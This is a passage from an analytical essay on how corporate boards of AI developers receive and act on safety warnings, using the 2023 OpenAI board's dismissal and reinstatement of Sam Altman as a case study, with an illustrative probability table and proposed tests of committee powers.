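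Outsiders can compare such policies only if companies publish them, and even a generous policy does not show whether the company follows it. OpenAI has said publicly that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and the October dispute is about whether that is true.

Better evidence may come from California, where the attorney general must publish an annual report from 1 January 2027 with anonymised figures on the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The figures will leave out reports that employees made only to their own companies. A developer's directors should already have those reports, and could publish how many there were, how long each took to reach the board and how many changed a decision.

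## Why informed boards still fail to act

Directors may hear a warning, believe it, and still be unable to do anything lasting about it. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back. Dismissing the chief executive is the greatest power a board has over management, but most of the directors who used it lost their seats.

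Much of what the public knows about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The witnesses were describing events more than two years old, and several had fallen out with Altman.

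### How the concerns reached the directors

In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent.

Many of the concerns came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022 and apparently gave it to him directly. She later passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who had already been talking to the independent directors. When they asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

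In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever says under oath that he sent the memo in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought would make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors left and the remaining majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

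Sutskever had a seat on the board and a senior job, yet he waited a year because he thought the board would not act. An ordinary employee would have had even more reason to wait. His memo alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman feedback. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). A manager who believes that has good reason to fear that a private complaint will get out.

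Directors could come under pressure too. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She claims that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it, because he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. Some of the pressure on her may therefore have been an honest objection to her conduct.

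### What the directors had not been told

Toner says that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. She also says that Altman did not tell the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and that he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (Fortune, 2024).

Toner's testimony, summarised in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, gives examples of the second problem. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner said that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without that board's approval. A later model, GPT-4 Turbo, came out in November 2023 without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

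Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, rejected Toner's account in The Economist. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair defence of the ChatGPT launch, since managers may not have expected it to matter, but it does not answer the complaint about safety reviews. That complaint is more serious because directors cannot judge a process they have false information about.

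The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo was weaker than the directors may have realised. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not questioned several other people named in the memo either, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is a reason to investigate further.

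Toner also testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". The directors had known for some time that they were getting too little information. They could have demanded written notice of every release well before November 2023, although Toner says Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when they raised concerns.

### How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

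On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told him by video call the next day. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples.

Other people soon gave their own explanations for Altman's removal. McCauley testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. A charity meant to benefit humanity could reasonably take that view in an extreme case, but the view was unlikely to win over employees who stood to lose their jobs and shares.

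Sutskever also recalled talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and it soon failed because of practical obstacles.

Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, but it could not vote out the directors of a non-profit. Instead, it announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported, and offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees. Those employees could now threaten to leave with little risk to themselves. More than 750 signed a letter saying they might join Altman at Microsoft. Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too.

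Murati helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman but did not defend the decision in public. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati said her concerns were entirely about management. She could have thought Altman a poor manager and still preferred his return to the company's collapse.

On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

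### The outside review and the former directors' response

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm concluded that the directors' public statement was accurate and that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

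Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process, which he called rushed, blaming the board's inexperience in "board matters". The finding about motives is harder to check without the full report. Taylor and Summers led the special committee while serving alongside the chief executive whose return they had to assess, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

Toner and McCauley stood by their decision in an article for The Economist in May 2024, Business Insider reported. They argued that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for outside regulation. They and the review disagree less than it may seem, because Toner has also denied that a technical breakthrough frightened the board into acting. She argues that directors could not oversee safety if they could not believe the chief executive, whatever the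 risk of any particular product.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument at the trial. He said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was true. His principle is still sound, because directors have to rely on the review process before they know whether a model is dangerous.

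The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 provides little evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, and more about whether directors can remove a popular chief executive they no longer trust.

### What each remedy would have changed

Teaching the directors about AI would probably have made little difference, because Toner worked on AI policy and Sutskever was one of the field's leading researchers. Rehearsing a chief executive's dismissal would have been more useful. A facilitator playing an angry employee could have asked what Altman had done wrong, and another playing Murati could have refused to answer. The directors would have learned in private that they had neither a convincing public explanation nor a successor willing to defend them.

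Expert access could have helped in two ways. An adviser with the right to read the Deployment Safety Board's records could have told directors which models that board had reviewed. An independent investigator could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo. The directors already had some advisers, whom WilmerHale interviewed, but they lacked a thorough inquiry. An inquiry would have been hard to keep from Altman, as Sutskever feared, but the directors could have put Altman on leave while it took place. Employees might still have rebelled, but temporary leave is easier to defend than a dismissal based partly on second-hand evidence.

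The independent directors already met without management, much as a committee would. A formal safety committee would have helped most if it also had the right to advance notice of releases and the power to delay them, as OpenAI's present committee does. The directors could then have delayed GPT-4 Turbo until someone produced a safety review. Hundreds of employees would be much less likely to resign over a week's delay than over Altman's dismissal.

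OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors after WilmerHale's review. A hotline in 2023 might have brought the directors evidence sooner and from more people. It would have had to send reports only to the independent directors, because Altman and Brockman sat on the board. But Murati's screenshots would still have identified her. The weekend after Altman's firing, the directors most needed someone to explain to colleagues why the board had acted, and an anonymous source could not have done that. Boards should therefore treat an anonymous report as a lead and look for documents that they can later show to staff.

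None of these remedies would have stopped employees from being able to leave together. But a committee with power over releases might have helped the directors avoid a confrontation in which that ability was decisive.

### How the remedies affect one another

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose someone raises half of all dangers, half of those warnings reach the directors, the directors understand 60 per cent of the warnings they receive, and act effectively on half of the ones they understand.

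| Situation | Raised | Reaches directors | Understood | Acted on | Dangers that lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Directors understand more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11.25% |
| More warnings raised and passed on | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 19.2% |
| Both improvements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 28.8% |
| Both, but the board cannot act | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0% |

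Better reporting has a larger effect than better understanding in the table mainly because it improves two steps. If it raised only the first step, to 0.8, the result would be 12 per cent, hardly more than better understanding achieves alone. The table therefore does not prove that hotlines are better than training.

The remedies make each other more valuable. Better understanding adds 3.75 percentage points at the starting values, but 9.6 points once more warnings reach the board. The remedies can also undermine each other. If a new channel raises reporting from 0.5 to 0.8 but sends directors so many reports that understanding falls from 0.6 to 0.375, the result is still 7.5 per cent. A company that opens a channel therefore also needs someone who can sort the reports.

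The table treats the steps as independent, but staff may stop reporting when nobody acts on their reports. If a timid board acts on only a tenth of the warnings it understands, the starting figure of 7.5 per cent falls to 1.5 per cent, assuming employees report as before. If employees also notice and raise only a fifth of dangers, it falls to 0.6 per cent. Sutskever's year of waiting is one example of this effect. The effect also works in the other direction, because employees who see a warning delay a launch have more reason to give another.

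Employees who lose faith in internal warnings may also speak outside the company. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticised the pace of AI development, a colleague wrote in a group chat that he had said what they had all been saying, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Directors who do not read such chats may be among the last to know how many employees share a concern, though the exchange does not show that Anthropic ignored anyone.

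Dangers also differ in how easy they are to see. Suppose half are obvious and pass each of the four steps nine times in ten, while the other half are subtle and pass each step one time in ten. About 33 per cent of all dangers then lead to action, compared with about 6 per cent if every danger had an even chance at each step. But nearly all the dangers acted on are obvious, and only one subtle danger in 10,000 leads to action. A board that judges its process by the warnings it has handled well may therefore be judging it only on obvious dangers.

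### Limits that no remedy removes

All four remedies depend on directors who can make enemies without losing their seats. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had no shareholders to answer to, yet three of the four who voted to remove Altman still had to leave. Their replacements would judge the next warning, and Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that they lacked the safety experience of the directors who left. Where founders or trustees control board seats, as at Anthropic, a director who challenges management also needs their support. Fixed terms would help a director resist a chief executive, but not much against a whole workforce threatening to leave.

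Money affects even directors who own no shares. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of the company it controls. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer said the stake was worth about $200 billion. If a cancelled launch reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would be $2 billion poorer, with less to spend on its charitable work. Directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, but this rule does not entirely remove the pressure, because a director can sincerely believe the mission needs the money.

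Competition discourages caution. The Irish Times article reports that some AI employees urged executives in September 2026 to pause development, while the companies worried about planned stock-market listings and Chinese competitors. The companies also feared that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. A board can stop its own company's model but not a rival's, and if its researchers leave for that rival, it may lose influence over how they do the work. In the 2023 crisis, Murati told Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI must not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

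Boards also often lack the time to act. If a board meets every 60 days and engineers find a hazard 20 days before a launch, the chance that a scheduled meeting falls in between is only one in three. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors would usually come too late as well. A committee with the power to approve releases avoids this problem because the launch has to wait until it meets.

### Whether powers work without being used

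Defenders of formal powers can reply that these powers can work even if directors rarely use them. If managers expect a committee to reject a poorly tested model, they will test it properly before asking for approval. A committee that never blocks a release could therefore be highly effective.

The reply is plausible, but the events of 2023 show that a legal power is not enough. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman at any time, yet by Toner's account he kept them poorly informed for years. He may have doubted that they would use the power. When they did, he lost his job for several days and faced an outside investigation, which might make any chief executive more careful with a board. But he returned to a board that had lost most of his critics, and a popular chief executive might conclude from this that directors cannot remove him.

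Compulsory risk committees had no measurable effect on risk at American banks, which is another reason to doubt that a quiet committee is deterring bad decisions. Those committees may have lacked credible powers, so the result does not disprove the claim, but anyone who makes it needs to support it with evidence.

Companies could test whether giving a committee the power to delay releases changes how managers behave. An internal auditor could record what share of planned safety tests managers had completed when they first proposed a launch date, both before and after the committee gains the power. If the power changes their conduct, that share should rise even if the committee never delays a release. The auditor would need to compare similar models, because testing may improve for other reasons.

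A second test would compare models on either side of the approval threshold. Suppose a model needs the committee's approval only if it scores above 70 on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Models that score 69 and 71 are nearly the same, so if managers test those scoring 71 much more thoroughly, the committee's power is the likely reason. If an unusually large number of models score 69, managers may be adjusting the evaluation to avoid the committee.

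Outsiders can't currently carry out either test. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed because companies don't have to publish much. An embedded evaluator with access to dated launch plans could make the comparison and publish only the totals.

A board can also keep its powers credible by using them in small ways. If a committee routinely delays a launch for a few days when a test is missing, managers learn that it is willing to say no, and employees learn that a delay does not destroy the company. OpenAI's directors had no history of such small interventions when they dismissed Altman.
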